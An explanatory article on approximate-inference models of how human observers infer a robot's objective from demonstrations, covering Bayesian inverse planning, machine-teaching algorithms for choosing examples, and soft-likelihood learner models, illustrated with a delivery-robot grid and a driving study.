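# Approximate-inference models of how people infer a robot's objective from examples

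## What an observer has to infer, and from what

Approximate-inference models of objective learning formally describe how a person who watches a robot act forms beliefs about what the robot is optimizing. They come from research on human–robot interaction and take much of their mathematics from cognitive psychology. Engineers want them mainly for teaching people a robot's objective. Software that has access to the objective can work out which examples of the robot's behavior would lead a person to the right belief soonest, but it needs some assumption about how people draw conclusions from examples. "Approximate" refers to the assumption that people draw these conclusions imperfectly.

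The practical reason to infer a robot's objective is to predict what the robot will do. Suppose a self-driving car has to change lanes soon and brakes sharply to merge behind another vehicle. A passenger who knows that this car puts safety far above speed expects the braking, and a passenger who doesn't may be frightened by it. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, start from this case and argue that people can anticipate a robot in situations they have never seen only if they have a good understanding of its objective. That understanding can be rough, and people don't need to be able to put it into words. They naturally acquire it by watching the robot, but this may take a long time and depends on what they see. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, notes that a robot's own actions influence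 whether people infer the right thing about it.

### The objective as a weighted sum

An objective, or reward function, assigns a score to everything the robot might do. Researchers in this area usually write it as a weighted sum of features, which are measurable aspects of behavior. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) explains the idea with highway driving. A driver keeps a safe following distance, stays clear of the curb and of pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps favors the middle lane, and avoids changing lanes too often. Each of these is a feature, and the weights set how much each one matters relative to the others. The weights are the hard part to specify, and Abbeel and Ng, though competent drivers, did not trust themselves to write down the weights for driving well.

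In symbols, the score of a trajectory $\xi$ is

$$R_w(\xi) = w_1\phi_1(\xi) + w_2\phi_2(\xi) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(\xi).$$

A trajectory is the path or sequence of actions the robot takes in one environment, such as a road layout or grid. The term $\phi_j(\xi)$ is the amount of feature $j$ that the trajectory accumulates, and $w_j$ is the weight on that feature. In every environment the robot follows the trajectory with the highest score.

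A delivery robot will serve as the running example. It is a simplified version of one from Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*. The robot carries a package across a grid on which some squares are muddy. Each step costs 1 and each mud patch it crosses costs a further 3, so one patch is as bad as three extra steps:

$$R(\xi) = -1 \times \text{steps} - 3 \times \text{mud patches}.$$

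The observer knows that a step costs 1 but not what mud costs. She thinks mud costs 1, 3 or 5, and considers each equally likely. The mud lies in different places on different grids, but the costs are the same on every grid, so everything she sees on any grid is evidence about the cost of mud.

This set-up assumes that the observer already knows which features matter, can see the whole map, and understands what every move does. Experiments in this literature usually make the same assumptions. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an earlier paper from Lee's group, assumes that the person knows the entire decision problem except the weights, and Huang and colleagues also assume that the relevant features are known. They note that a weighted sum loses no generality, because a feature can be as complicated as one likes. This is true for the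 robot, but the observer would need to have those complicated features in mind already.

### Why most behavior reveals little

If the delivery robot is on a grid with no mud near its route, it walks straight to the destination whether the penalty for mud is 1, 3 or 5, so the observer learns nothing about the penalty. She also learns nothing about it if a mud patch blocks the direct route and the only way around takes ten extra steps, because the robot should wade through even at a penalty of 5.

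If the detour is shortened to two steps, the robot should go through the mud if the mud penalty is 1 step, and around it if the penalty is 3 or 5. With a four-step detour, it should go around only if the penalty is 5. Lee and colleagues describe such examples as bounds. A robot that takes a two-step detour shows that the penalty is at least two steps, and a robot that declines a four-step detour shows that it is no more than four.

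In driving, some situations also reveal more about the objective than others. A car alone on a highway keeps to its lane at the speed limit, however its designers balanced efficiency against distance from other cars. If it has to merge into an occupied lane, it must either speed up and cut in or slow down and follow, and its choice shows how they balanced the two. Huang and colleagues remark that in most of the situations their driving simulator can produce, the car reaches its goal without interacting with the other vehicle. A passenger who just rides along will therefore mostly see examples that fit an aggressive car and a timid one equally well.

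In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine version of this problem, a program infers an objective from observed behavior. The difficulty is that a large set of objectives makes the same behavior optimal. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) called this degeneracy, and a current textbook, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), still describes the problem as inherently ill-posed for this reason.

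*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) analyzes this degeneracy, and most of it is harmless or can be removed. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change what the robot does. An objective that gives every outcome the same score also fits any behavior, because no action then scores better than another. No amount of evidence removes these two ambiguities, but they don't make predictions worse. In the delivery example, fixing the penalty for each step at 1 removes both.

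The remaining ambiguity comes from too little evidence, and observing the agent in new environments can provide more. Amin and Singh describe an agent in a walled grid that always takes a shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps a second square, y, is mildly rewarding too and the agent passes through it whenever a shortest path to x allows. The agent's behavior in the first grid fits both explanations, but an observer can distinguish them by moving the walls. In one rearranged grid, the agent goes to y when y is at most four steps away and x is at least eleven, which shows that y has value and roughly how much.

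They also measured the effect in simulation. On a 10-by-10 grid, one square carried a reward of 10, five carried a reward of 1, and the rest carried nothing. They tried many procedures that observed the agent in a single maze, and even the best had an average error above 5 on the square whose reward it estimated least accurately. They also proved that an experimenter free to design any environment needs only a small number of them, growing with the logarithm of the number of states, to determine the objective to any chosen precision (up to the harmless ambiguities). In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) reached a related result for agents that randomize their actions in a particular way, known as entropy regularization. The behavior of such agents in sufficiently different environments determines the objective up to an added constant.

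So how much an observer can infer about the robot's objective depends mostly on how varied the environments are. These results are for machines with unlimited time to compute, though. They show what the evidence permits someone to conclude, which may differ from what a person actually concludes.

### Inverse planning and Bayes' rule

Planning works out which actions serve an objective, and inverse planning works back from actions to the goals or objectives that would make them sensible. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed it as a theory of how people understand one another. They compared it to the familiar view that vision inverts graphics, recovering a scene from the image it produces. The ability may start in infancy. Baker and colleagues cite work by György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and others in which infants of six to twelve months,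 given any two of an agent's surroundings, action and goal, could infer the likely third. In Baker and colleagues' own experiments, adults judged the goals of agents moving through simple mazes.

Their agents had goals such as reaching a marked square. Replacing the goal by a set of weights gives the version that robotics needs. Let $w$ be one candidate set of weights, and let $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_n$ be the trajectories that the robot took in environments $E_1, \dots, E_n$. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence, gives

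$$P(w \mid \xi_1, \dots, \xi_n) \;\propto\; P(w) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(\xi_i \mid w, E_i).$$

The left side is the posterior, the observer's belief in $w$ after seeing the examples. $P(w)$ is the prior, her belief before seeing them. Each factor in the product is a likelihood, the probability she would assign to that trajectory if $w$ were the robot's true weights. The factors multiply because, once the weights are fixed, the robot's behavior on one grid gives no further information about its behavior on another. The sign $\propto$ means that she rescales the results to sum to one.

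On the grid with the two-step detour, the robot goes around the mud. The observer starts with a probability of one third for each candidate mud cost: 1, 3 and 5. If she gives a likelihood of 1 to trajectories that are optimal under a candidate cost and 0 to all others, then 1 gets a likelihood of 0, because going around would be a mistake at that cost, and 3 and 5 each get a likelihood of 1. After rescaling, she believes 3 and 5 with probability one half each.

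The observer uses the same ingredients to predict what the robot will do on a new grid. She works out what it would do under each candidate objective and weights the answers by her belief in that objective. Suppose the new grid has a mud patch with a four-step detour. Half her belief is on a mud penalty of 5, under which the robot would take the detour, and half is on a penalty of 3, under which it would walk through the mud. She therefore gives the two routes even odds, although the robot will in fact walk through the mud.

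### Two meanings of "approximate"

The posterior in Bayes' rule depends on the prior and the likelihood, and the all-or-nothing likelihood above is strict. It describes what may be called an exact learner, who rules out every objective under which the trajectory is not optimal. For each candidate objective, such a learner must be able to tell whether any other trajectory would have scored even slightly higher. Huang and colleagues doubt that people can do this. A human observer lacks the robot's precise record of where everything was, and may not distinguish a perfect trajectory from a very slightly worse one.

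One thing "approximate" can mean, then, is imprecision in judging whether a trajectory is optimal. The usual way to express it is a soft likelihood, also called a Boltzmann likelihood:

$$P(\xi \mid w, E) \;\propto\; e^{\beta R_w(\xi)}.$$

The larger the parameter $\beta$, the more strongly the observer counts a small shortfall in score as evidence against a candidate. When $\beta$ is near zero, she gives such shortfalls almost no weight. In the two-step example, a mud cost of 1 now becomes less probable but is not ruled out, because under that cost the detour scores only one point below the direct route.

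The other meaning concerns the calculation. A person can apply Bayes' rule to three candidates on paper, but when an objective has five weights that can each take any value, there are too many candidates to list, and a program has to use a sample. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) presents an algorithm that moves at random through the space of objectives, spending more time where the posterior is high, and then averages the objectives it visited. Lee and colleagues use a particle filter, a small weighted collection of hypotheses (the particles) that the program reweights after each example and replenishes when too few of them still carry any weight. In such cases the program only estimates the posterior, though the posterior itself may be well defined.

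The two are easy to confuse because many models contain both. Ramachandran and Amir combine a soft likelihood with sampling, and *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) combines soft planning with particle filters. But either can occur alone, and they predict different mistakes. An observer who applies the soft rule to all three mud costs and calculates correctly is imprecise only in judging optimality. Another observer might judge optimality perfectly but be able to consider only one hypothesis, such as "mud costs 5". The two-step detour fits that hypothesis, so he keeps it. When the detour takes four steps, he confidently predicts that the robot will go around the mud, and he is wrong even though he has misjudged no trajectory.

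The algorithm alone doesn't show whether a sampling method such as a particle filter is just a computational convenience or a hypothesis that people consider only a few possibilities at a time.

Psychologists mostly assumed a soft likelihood from the start. Baker and colleagues let their agents choose the best action only with some probability, governed by a parameter $\beta$. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, gave their observer the same kind of rule, but larger values of their parameter mean noisier choices, the opposite of $\beta$. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) applies an exponential rule to the costs of plans. In these models the softness represents the observer's belief that agents plan imperfectly. Huang and colleagues instead assume that the robot is perfectly optimal and the observer is imprecise, which can lead to the same formula.

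The "exact" learner in the robotics papers is much stricter than what psychologists normally mean by a Bayesian observer. If examples chosen for a soft learner teach people better than examples chosen for an exact one, that is useful to robot designers, but it is evidence against a model that few psychologists would have proposed for people.

### Choosing the environments

Machine teaching is the problem of computing which examples would lead a given learner to a given conclusion. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018) describes it as the inverse of machine learning, because the teacher already has the answer and looks for the data that will teach it to the learner most efficiently. Ho and colleagues illustrate the idea with the concept "even number". The sets {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} both contain only correct examples, but a beginner who saw only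 the first would probably conclude that the concept was "the number 2".

For a robot with true weights $w^*$, Huang and colleagues state the task as a search for the environments that maximize

$$P(w^* \mid \xi^*_{E_1}, \dots, \xi^*_{E_n}),$$

where $\xi^*_E$ is the robot's best trajectory in environment $E$. An example is thus an environment together with what the robot does there, and only the environment is open to choice. The robot never performs for its audience. Human teachers do: in the experiments of Ho and colleagues, people who had to show a partner which colored tiles were safe took roundabout routes across the safe colors, and sometimes looped back and forth over them, when people who merely did the task walked straight to the goal. A robot that exaggerated like this might teach faster, but it would be showing behavior that its own objective does not recommend, and an observer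 who took it at face value would learn the wrong weights.

The probability in that expression comes from the observer model, not from an actual person. If the model is wrong, the software will pick examples that convince the modeled observer but don't change a real person's beliefs.

Learning the true weights is also only a means to predicting the robot's behavior, and an observer can do either without the other. An observer who settles on a mud cost of 5 still predicts the delivery robot correctly where the detour takes two, six or ten steps, but not where it takes four. Someone who knows the exact cost may still mispredict on a cluttered grid because finding the best route is hard. Huang and colleagues could not ask their participants to write down a vector of weights, so they asked them to pick out the car's trajectory in new situations.

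## Choosing the fewest examples for an ideal learner, and why people need more

The exact learner is the easiest observer to choose examples for. She needs very few, and two are enough in the delivery world. The observer models in later sections keep much of the procedure described here but change the learner.

### From an example to a constraint

In symbols, the exact learner's all-or-nothing likelihood is

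$$P(\xi^*_E \mid w, E) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } w \cdot \phi(\xi^*_E) \ge w \cdot \phi(\xi) \text{ for every trajectory } \xi \text{ possible in } E,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\phi(\xi)$ lists a trajectory's feature totals, so $w \cdot \phi(\xi)$ is its score. Moving everything to one side turns each comparison with an alternative into

$$w \cdot \big(\phi(\xi^*_E) - \phi(\xi)\big) \ge 0.$$

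The inequality depends only on the difference between the two lists of feature totals. In the space of all possible weights, it defines a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. The boundary passes through the origin because multiplying all the weights by a positive number never changes which trajectory is better.

Suppose the delivery robot's direct route takes $n$ steps and crosses one mud patch, while the way around takes $n+2$ steps and crosses none. The robot goes around. Compared with the alternative, the shown trajectory has two more steps and one fewer mud patch, so

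$$2w_{\text{steps}} - w_{\text{mud}} \ge 0.$$

The observer knows that $w_{\text{steps}} = -1$, which gives $w_{\text{mud}} \le -2$, so the penalty for a mud patch is at least 2. On a second grid, the robot walks through one mud patch instead of taking four extra steps to go around it. This gives $-4w_{\text{steps}} + w_{\text{mud}} \ge 0$, so the penalty is at most 4. Of the three penalties she started with, the first bound rules out 1 and the second rules out 5, which leaves her certain that the penalty is 3.

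If she had allowed for every number and not just three, she would be left with the whole range from 2 to 4. This may not matter, because all penalties strictly between 2 and 4 lead to the same behavior as long as the robot only ever weighs one mud patch against a detour. On a grid where the robot moves up, down, left or right, any two routes between the same squares differ by an even number of steps, so no detour adds exactly three. To narrow the range, she would need grids with more mud. If a robot walks eight extra steps to avoid three patches but won't walk ten, the penalty for each patch is between 2⅔ and 3⅓.

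A behavior's equivalence class is the set of weights that would produce that behavior. For a single example, this is the set of weights under which that trajectory is optimal, which is the intersection of the example's half-spaces. For a policy, a rule that gives the robot's action in every situation, it is the set of weights under which the whole policy is optimal. Teaching is complete when the examples have narrowed the observer's set of possible weights to the policy's equivalence class. She may still have the wrong weights, but any weights left in the set, except those that make the objective constant, predict the robot correctly.

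The same geometry works with more features. The full version of the delivery robot also values a recharging station, so it has three weights. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* fixes the length of the weight vector, which places all the candidates on the surface of a sphere. Each example rules out part of that surface. More informative examples leave a smaller area, and the two-step detour leaves very little.

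### Adding one example at a time

A program that wants the best set of examples can't try every set. With 21,216 environments, the number in the driving study by Huang and colleagues, there are about 1.6 trillion ways to choose three. The usual solution is a greedy search, which picks the single best example, then the best one to add to it, and so on. Huang (2019), in *Optimizing for Robot Transparency*, a doctoral thesis that extends the driving study, sets the procedure out like this:

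1. Draw a large sample of candidate weights (1,000 in the driving study) and assume that the learner finds them all equally likely.
2. For each environment, compute the robot's best trajectory and the probability that the learner would give to the true weights after seeing it.
3. Add the environment that gives the highest probability, and update the learner's beliefs.
4. Repeat until no environment raises the probability any further, or until there are ten examples.

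The exact learner always spreads her belief evenly over the surviving candidates, so step 2 only requires counting how many wrong candidates each example would eliminate and choosing the example that eliminates the most.

Greedy search can miss the smallest set of examples. Suppose there are six wrong objectives, A to F. One example eliminates A, B and C, another eliminates D, E and F, and a third eliminates A, B, D and E. The greedy program picks the third example first because it eliminates the most objectives. It then needs the other two to eliminate C and F, so it uses three examples when those two alone would have been enough.

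The loss is limited, though, because the number of eliminated objectives is a submodular function of the examples: adding an example to a collection never eliminates more objectives than adding it to a smaller collection contained in that one. Huang explains that an exact learner rules out the same candidates whenever she sees a given example, so showing it later can't eliminate more, and may eliminate fewer if other examples have already removed some of them. No example brings a candidate back, either. For functions like this, George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved in 1978 that a greedy choice achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 percent, of what the best collection of the same size achieves. In the example with six objectives, two greedy examples eliminate five.

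The number of eliminated candidates has this property, but the learner's confidence does not. In the delivery world, the refused four-step detour raises the probability of the true cost from one third to one half if the observer sees it first, and from one half to one if she sees it second. It eliminates one candidate either way, but it raises her confidence more when fewer candidates are left. The guarantee also depends on the learner never forgetting an example and never thinking of a new hypothesis.

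### Teaching machines

The method began as a way of teaching machines. *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012) used a program to choose the starting squares for demonstrations of a route across a map. In one task, crossing dark ground carried a higher penalty than crossing light ground. The program selected a single demonstration as sufficient, starting where the length of the route and the penalty for the ground were in balance. Taking the long way around from there showed how bad the dark ground was. A learner that saw demonstrations from random starting squares needed about 16 times as many to do as well. On a second map, where the robot chose between two goals, it needed about 8 times as many.

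To judge how much uncertainty was left, Cakmak and Lopes sampled random weight vectors in a box and counted those that satisfied every constraint. In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum showed that this method estimates volumes badly when there are many features, and that it needs a stopping threshold that differs from task to task. It also fails when the program demonstrates two equally good actions from the same square, because the two inequalities combine into an equation. The weights that satisfy the equation form a flat sheet with no volume, so the estimated uncertainty falls to zero and the program stops teaching, even though every weight vector on the sheet is still a candidate.

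Their replacement, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), computes the half-spaces that define the policy's equivalence class and discards the redundant ones. It then repeatedly picks the demonstration that covers the most remaining half-spaces, until all are covered. On 20 random grids with eight features, SCOT took about a second and chose about 17 state–action pairs (a situation together with what the robot does in it). A learner trained on them chose a wrong action in 0.7 percent of situations. The volume method, with ten million samples, took almost three hours and stopped too early, at about 8 pairs, so its learner chose a wrong action in 19 percent of situations.

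Brown and Niekum also state the $1 - 1/e$ guarantee for SCOT, but it fits their problem less well because it describes how much of the list a fixed number of examples covers. SCOT tries to cover the whole list with as few examples as possible. The standard guarantee for greedy search on that problem is weaker, allowing the number of examples to exceed the minimum by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the list's length.

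In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply this kind of selection across many environments. They prove that a single environment can leave the reward ambiguous even with unlimited feedback. Their algorithm therefore first picks a few environments that together expose every available constraint on the reward, then picks the feedback to give in each. The feedback can be a demonstration, a comparison of two trajectories, a correction or an emergency stop. With a budget of five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed the range of possible reward weights most, because one demonstration implies a constraint for every alternative the robot passed up, while a comparison supplies only one.

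The learner then had to act in ten grid worlds not used in the teaching. It earned as much reward as the best policy in these, and almost as much in a second set of worlds where it had to avoid lava. With the same amount of feedback spread at random over the environments, it lost reward in both sets of worlds. But the learner was a program that drew every conclusion the constraints allowed, and the feedback contained no mistakes. Larian and colleagues leave noisy human feedback and continuous domains, such as driving, to future work.

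### One example out of 21,216

Huang and colleagues applied the greedy search to driving, with people as the intended audience. Their simulated car shared a three-lane highway with one other vehicle, and its objective had five features: closeness to the other car, acceleration, deviation from its initial speed, turning, and distance from its goal. They varied the goal and the other vehicle's lane, position and speed to get the 21,216 environments. The program could show up to ten examples, but it chose only one for the exact learner.

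One example was enough because, in that environment, the best trajectory under every other candidate objective differed at least slightly from the car's actual trajectory. The exact learner ignores the size of the difference. If the car would have turned a fraction of a degree less under some candidate, she rejects that candidate as firmly as one under which the car would have braked and merged behind.

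The delivery robot's route reveals less about its objective than a car's trajectory does, because the robot can only take whole steps and its best route stays the same over a wide range of penalties for mud. A car's position and speed vary continuously, so a small change in the weights usually moves its best trajectory a little. An observer with perfect measurements and unlimited planning ability could work out the weights from almost any drive in which all the features matter. The exact learner therefore needs fewer examples for the driving problem than for the delivery problem, even though driving is the harder problem for a person.

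Huang and colleagues also tested eight sequences of examples on simulated learners. One sequence was chosen for the exact learner, six were chosen for less precise learners, and one was random. All eight, including the random one, taught the exact learner the true objective with certainty. But the random sequence was very uninformative for every other simulated learner.

This makes the exact learner nearly useless as a guide to choosing examples for people. Under this model, one example is better than eight only because it is fewer, since every sequence teaches the objective fully. If people learn more from some examples than from others, as Huang and colleagues expected, the exact learner can't be an accurate model of them. People who saw the single example later predicted the car's behavior less accurately than people whose examples were chosen using the best approximate model.

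### What the exact learner can do that people can't

To use the driving example as intended, a passenger would have to work out the best trajectory under each of 1,000 objectives and compare each trajectory with what the car did. She would also have to know all five features, although real passengers may attend to only some of them.

She would need a perfect memory too. Suppose the delivery observer has forgotten the two-step detour by the time she sees the robot refuse the four-step one. The second example rules out a cost of 5 but leaves 1 and 3. The program treats her as certain of 3 and shows her no more examples, but she thinks the robot is equally likely to take or refuse the next two-step detour.

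The exact learner also considers alternatives that wouldn't occur to a person. A program can't list every trajectory, so in practice it goes through the shown path state by state, tries each other action the robot could have taken there, and assumes that the robot behaves optimally afterwards. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues that people instead think of a few alternatives, based on what they currently believe about the robot. Someone who has just watched the robot avoid mud expects it to avoid mud again, and compares its actual path with a complete detour. The program also considers paths that make sense under no objective, such as starting to go around the mud and then turning back into it.

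As a result, the program can overrate an example whose lesson depends on alternatives the person never thinks of, and underrate one that contradicts what she firmly expected. Seeing the robot reject the four-step detour is valuable to someone who has concluded that it strongly avoids mud, because the choice surprises her.

People may do better than the exact learner in one respect. The exact learner doesn't consider that someone chose the examples, whereas a person who knows that a teacher picked them can ask why. Brown and Niekum built a learner that does this by favoring objectives under which the examples look both optimal and well chosen. In one of their cases, a single demonstration on a row of colored squares fits several different preferences between the colors. Their learner favors the objective that treats two of the colors as equally good, because a teacher with other preferences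 would have shown a more revealing path. In a simulated task of sorting balls into bins, it learned faster from well-chosen demonstrations than a standard learner did. The exact learner is "ideal" only in how precisely it reasons about the robot, and a learner that also reasons about the teacher can sometimes need fewer examples.

The exact learner's worst weakness is that she can't recover from a contradiction. After the two delivery examples, she has ruled out every cost except 3. On a third grid, she sees the robot take a four-step detour around what looks like a single mud patch. Perhaps the robot's sensor failed or she overlooked a second patch. The detour rules out 3. It would fit a cost of 5, but she eliminated that earlier and can't bring it back. Every candidate now has probability zero, so Bayes' rule can't rescale the probabilities to sum to one.

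The same thing can happen when the robot behaves perfectly, because a teaching program may also learn about the observer from her answers. If the program assumes that she has absorbed both examples, and she then predicts a detour where the robot would wade through, her answer contradicts its model of her beliefs. Lee and colleagues cite this as a reason to abandon exact inference, since students commonly fail tests on things they were supposed to have learned. Their model still turns each example into a half-space, as *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) does, but it only lowers the probability of hypotheses on the wrong side of the boundary, and lowers it more the further they lie from it.

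## Modeling an observer who judges imprecisely

An unexpected detour left the exact learner with no candidates because she treated each of her judgments as certain. The soft likelihood avoids this, since it never rules a candidate out. In full, it is

$$P(\xi \mid w, E) = \frac{e^{\beta R_w(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'} e^{\beta R_w(\xi')}},$$

where the sum runs over every trajectory $\xi'$ that the robot could have taken in environment $E$. Dividing by this sum, the normalizer, makes the probabilities add up to one. The parameter $\beta$ is the observer's sharpness.

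If the robot has only two sensible routes, A and B, the formula reduces to a logistic curve:

$$P(A \mid w) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(R_w(A) - R_w(B))}}.$$

The probabilities depend only on the gap between the two scores. At a sharpness of 1, the better route gets a probability of 73 percent if its score is one point higher, 88 percent if it is two points higher and 95 percent if it is three.

### Same bounds, wider gaps

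After seeing the robot take a two-step detour around one mud patch but not a four-step detour around another, the exact learner was certain that mud costs 3. A soft learner with a sharpness of 1 learns much less from these two examples. The table gives the probability she assigns to each choice under each mud cost, and her belief after seeing both examples.

| Mud cost | Takes the two-step detour | Refuses the four-step detour | Product | Belief |
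|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 24% |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 51% |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 24% |

Her belief in the true cost has risen from 33 percent to only 51 percent because both decisions were close. If mud costs 3, the detour on the first grid and the mud on the second are each better by a single point. Where a wrong cost makes the other route better, it also does so by only one point, so she has little evidence against that cost.

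If each grid instead has two mud patches in the way and the detours double to four steps and eight, the robot still goes around on the first grid and wades through on the second. The exact learner gets the same bounds as before. Taking four extra steps to avoid two patches implies a cost of at least 2 per patch, and refusing to take eight implies at most 4. But the soft learner's likelihoods depend on the size of the gaps, which have all doubled. Her likelihood for the true cost rises to 0.88 on each grid, the wrong costs get 0.12 where they fail, and her belief in the truth reaches 77 percent.

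This is why programs that assume different learners choose different examples. A program teaching the exact learner treats the two pairs as equally good, so it may show an example that the wrong objectives fit only slightly worse than the right one. A program teaching the soft learner searches for examples where that difference is large.

The soft learner can also recover from surprises. Suppose that after the original pair she sees the robot take a four-step detour around what looks like a single patch, the observation that made the exact learner fail. Her belief in a cost of 5 rises to 55 percent, but she keeps 42 percent on a cost of 3, so a few more ordinary examples would restore her earlier belief.

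The formula assumes, perhaps wrongly, that people judge absolute gaps, so a two-point gap between long routes is as easy to see as one between short routes. If people instead judge differences in proportion to the totals, as they do with many physical quantities, doubling every total would help them less than it helps the soft learner, or not at all.

### A noisy robot or an imprecise observer

Machine learning researchers know the soft likelihood mainly from *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008). They wanted to learn the preferences of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh from over 100,000 miles of location data. No single objective made all the recorded routes optimal, because drivers make mistakes and a road map leaves out things that drivers care about. So they looked for a probability distribution over routes whose average feature totals (miles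 of highway, number of left turns and so on) matched those of the drivers. Many distributions do, and they chose the one with the highest entropy, which adds no preference beyond what the match requires. This distribution has the exponential form above, so routes with equal scores are equally likely and a route's probability grows exponentially with its score.

The model predicted withheld trips fairly well. The route it rated most likely shared 79 percent of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72 percent for a prediction based on travel time.

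In the taxi study, the randomness belongs to the driver, whereas Huang and colleagues put it in the observer. They measure the misfit of a candidate $w$ by how far the shown trajectory $\xi^*$ falls short of the best one under that candidate, $\xi^w$:

$$d_r = R_w(\xi^w) - R_w(\xi^*), \qquad P(\xi^* \mid w) \propto e^{-\beta d_r}.$$

The two formulas agree because $e^{-\beta d_r}$ equals $e^{\beta R_w(\xi^*)}$ divided by $e^{\beta R_w(\xi^w)}$. For a given candidate and environment, the divisor does not depend on the robot's trajectory, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalized.

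Whether the inference counts as "approximate" therefore depends on how one interprets the formula. In an introductory grid example, Huang's thesis uses a likelihood proportional to exponentiated reward, and Huang calls this exact inference because the person is assumed to perceive the trajectory and compute its reward perfectly. In the driving chapter of the same thesis, Huang uses the same form as a model of approximate inference.

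The observer should expect different behavior from the robot under the two accounts. Suppose she has become certain that mud carries a penalty of 3, and the robot reaches a grid with a four-step detour around one patch. If she thinks the robot is noisy, with a sharpness of 1, she should expect it to take the detour 27 percent of the time. If she thinks the robot is perfect and doubts only her own judgment, she should expect it to walk through the mud, provided she can work out the best route. The accounts also differ in how much she can learn from a repeated choice. A noisy robot that makes the same choice twice gives her two pieces of evidence. When a perfect robot repeats a choice on the same grid, the second choice adds no new information about the robot, and it helps only if she sees more clearly the second time. Multiplying likelihoods counts both choices in full in either case.

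### The routes the robot did not take

The normalizer makes the probability of a trajectory depend on what else the robot could have done, and this has some odd effects.

On the grid with the two-step detour, a soft learner who sees only that example assigns a probability of 49 percent to a mud cost of 5. If the map had three equally long routes through mud, each crossing one patch, and the robot took the same detour, her belief in a cost of 5 would rise to 60 percent, because the robot rejected three muddy routes instead of one. This increase makes some sense if the robot is noisy, since a robot choosing carelessly would have ended up in the mud more often, but it makes little sense if the observer's only difficulty is comparing scores, because all three muddy routes have the same score.

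Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, trace the problem to the formula's origin in the choice axiom of the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, which describes choices among distinct options, such as products on a shelf. Trajectories are different because each has countless near-copies. Bobu and colleagues tested the formula on people choosing a route across a grid. With one good route on the left of an obstacle and one on the right, 47.5 percent chose the left. A second group also saw two more good routes on the right, very similar to the one already there. The standard formula predicted that 23 percent of this group would go left, but 41 percent did.

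Their alternative divides each trajectory's weight by a measure of how many trajectories are similar to it. It predicted 47.5 percent, within sampling error of the result for the 37 people in that group. In the delivery example, this correction would count the three muddy routes as one option because their feature totals are identical, which would return the learner to 49 percent. However, the experiment tested how people choose routes themselves, and they might expect something different from a robot.

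Some models, including the one Ramachandran and Amir used, introduce another distortion by normalizing the exponential rule over individual actions instead of whole trajectories. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good paths, two of which begin with the same step. A rule for whole paths gives each a probability of one third. A rule for actions gives one half to the path that starts alone and one quarter to each of the other two. An observer using the action rule would find some good routes less probable merely because they contain more forks. Huang cites this as the reason for working with whole trajectories.

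### Five approximate learners

The soft likelihood with a gap in reward is one of a family of models that Huang and colleagues built by varying what the observer does with a candidate that fits imperfectly and how she measures the misfit.

She can respond to a misfit $d$ in either of these ways:

$$P(\xi^* \mid w) \propto \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d \le \tau\\ 0 & \text{if } d > \tau \end{cases} \qquad\text{or}\qquad P(\xi^* \mid w) \propto e^{-\beta d}.$$

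An observer who follows the rule on the left eliminates candidates, as the exact learner does, but keeps any whose misfit is within a tolerance $\tau$. An observer who follows the rule on the right never eliminates candidates, but gradually lowers the weight of those that fit badly. The rule on the left is the same as the exact learner's when $\tau = 0$ and misfit is measured in reward.

Huang and colleagues combine these rules with three measures of misfit, and each stands for a different human limitation.

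The reward-based measure of misfit above describes a person who has trouble comparing total scores. If the robot's trajectory earns 9.8 points under a candidate objective and the best possible trajectory earns 10, she can't tell that the robot's scored lower, so she keeps that candidate even if the two trajectories look nothing alike.

Measuring it in physical position describes a person whose eyes are the problem. The misfit is the average distance, over time, between where the robot was and where it would have been under the candidate:

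$$d_e = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left\lVert s_t^{w} - s_t^{*} \right\rVert.$$

Here $s_t^*$ is the robot's position at time $t$ and $s_t^w$ is the position it would have had. This person confuses trajectories that look alike, even if one scores far worse. Huang takes straight-line distance to roughly match how people perceive similarity between object locations. Computing this distance requires trajectories of equal length, which the driving simulator supplies. If the lengths differed, a program would first have to align the trajectories in time.

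The coarsest measure compares only the strategies, or qualitative types, of trajectories. In the driving study, a car that had to merge into an occupied lane could go ahead of the other vehicle or behind it. A car stuck behind a slower one could stay there or pass, and one with a tailgater could change lanes or speed up. The misfit is zero if the shown trajectory and the candidate's best trajectory use the same strategy, and infinite if they don't. This models a person who notices that the car merged behind the other vehicle, but not how closely or abruptly.

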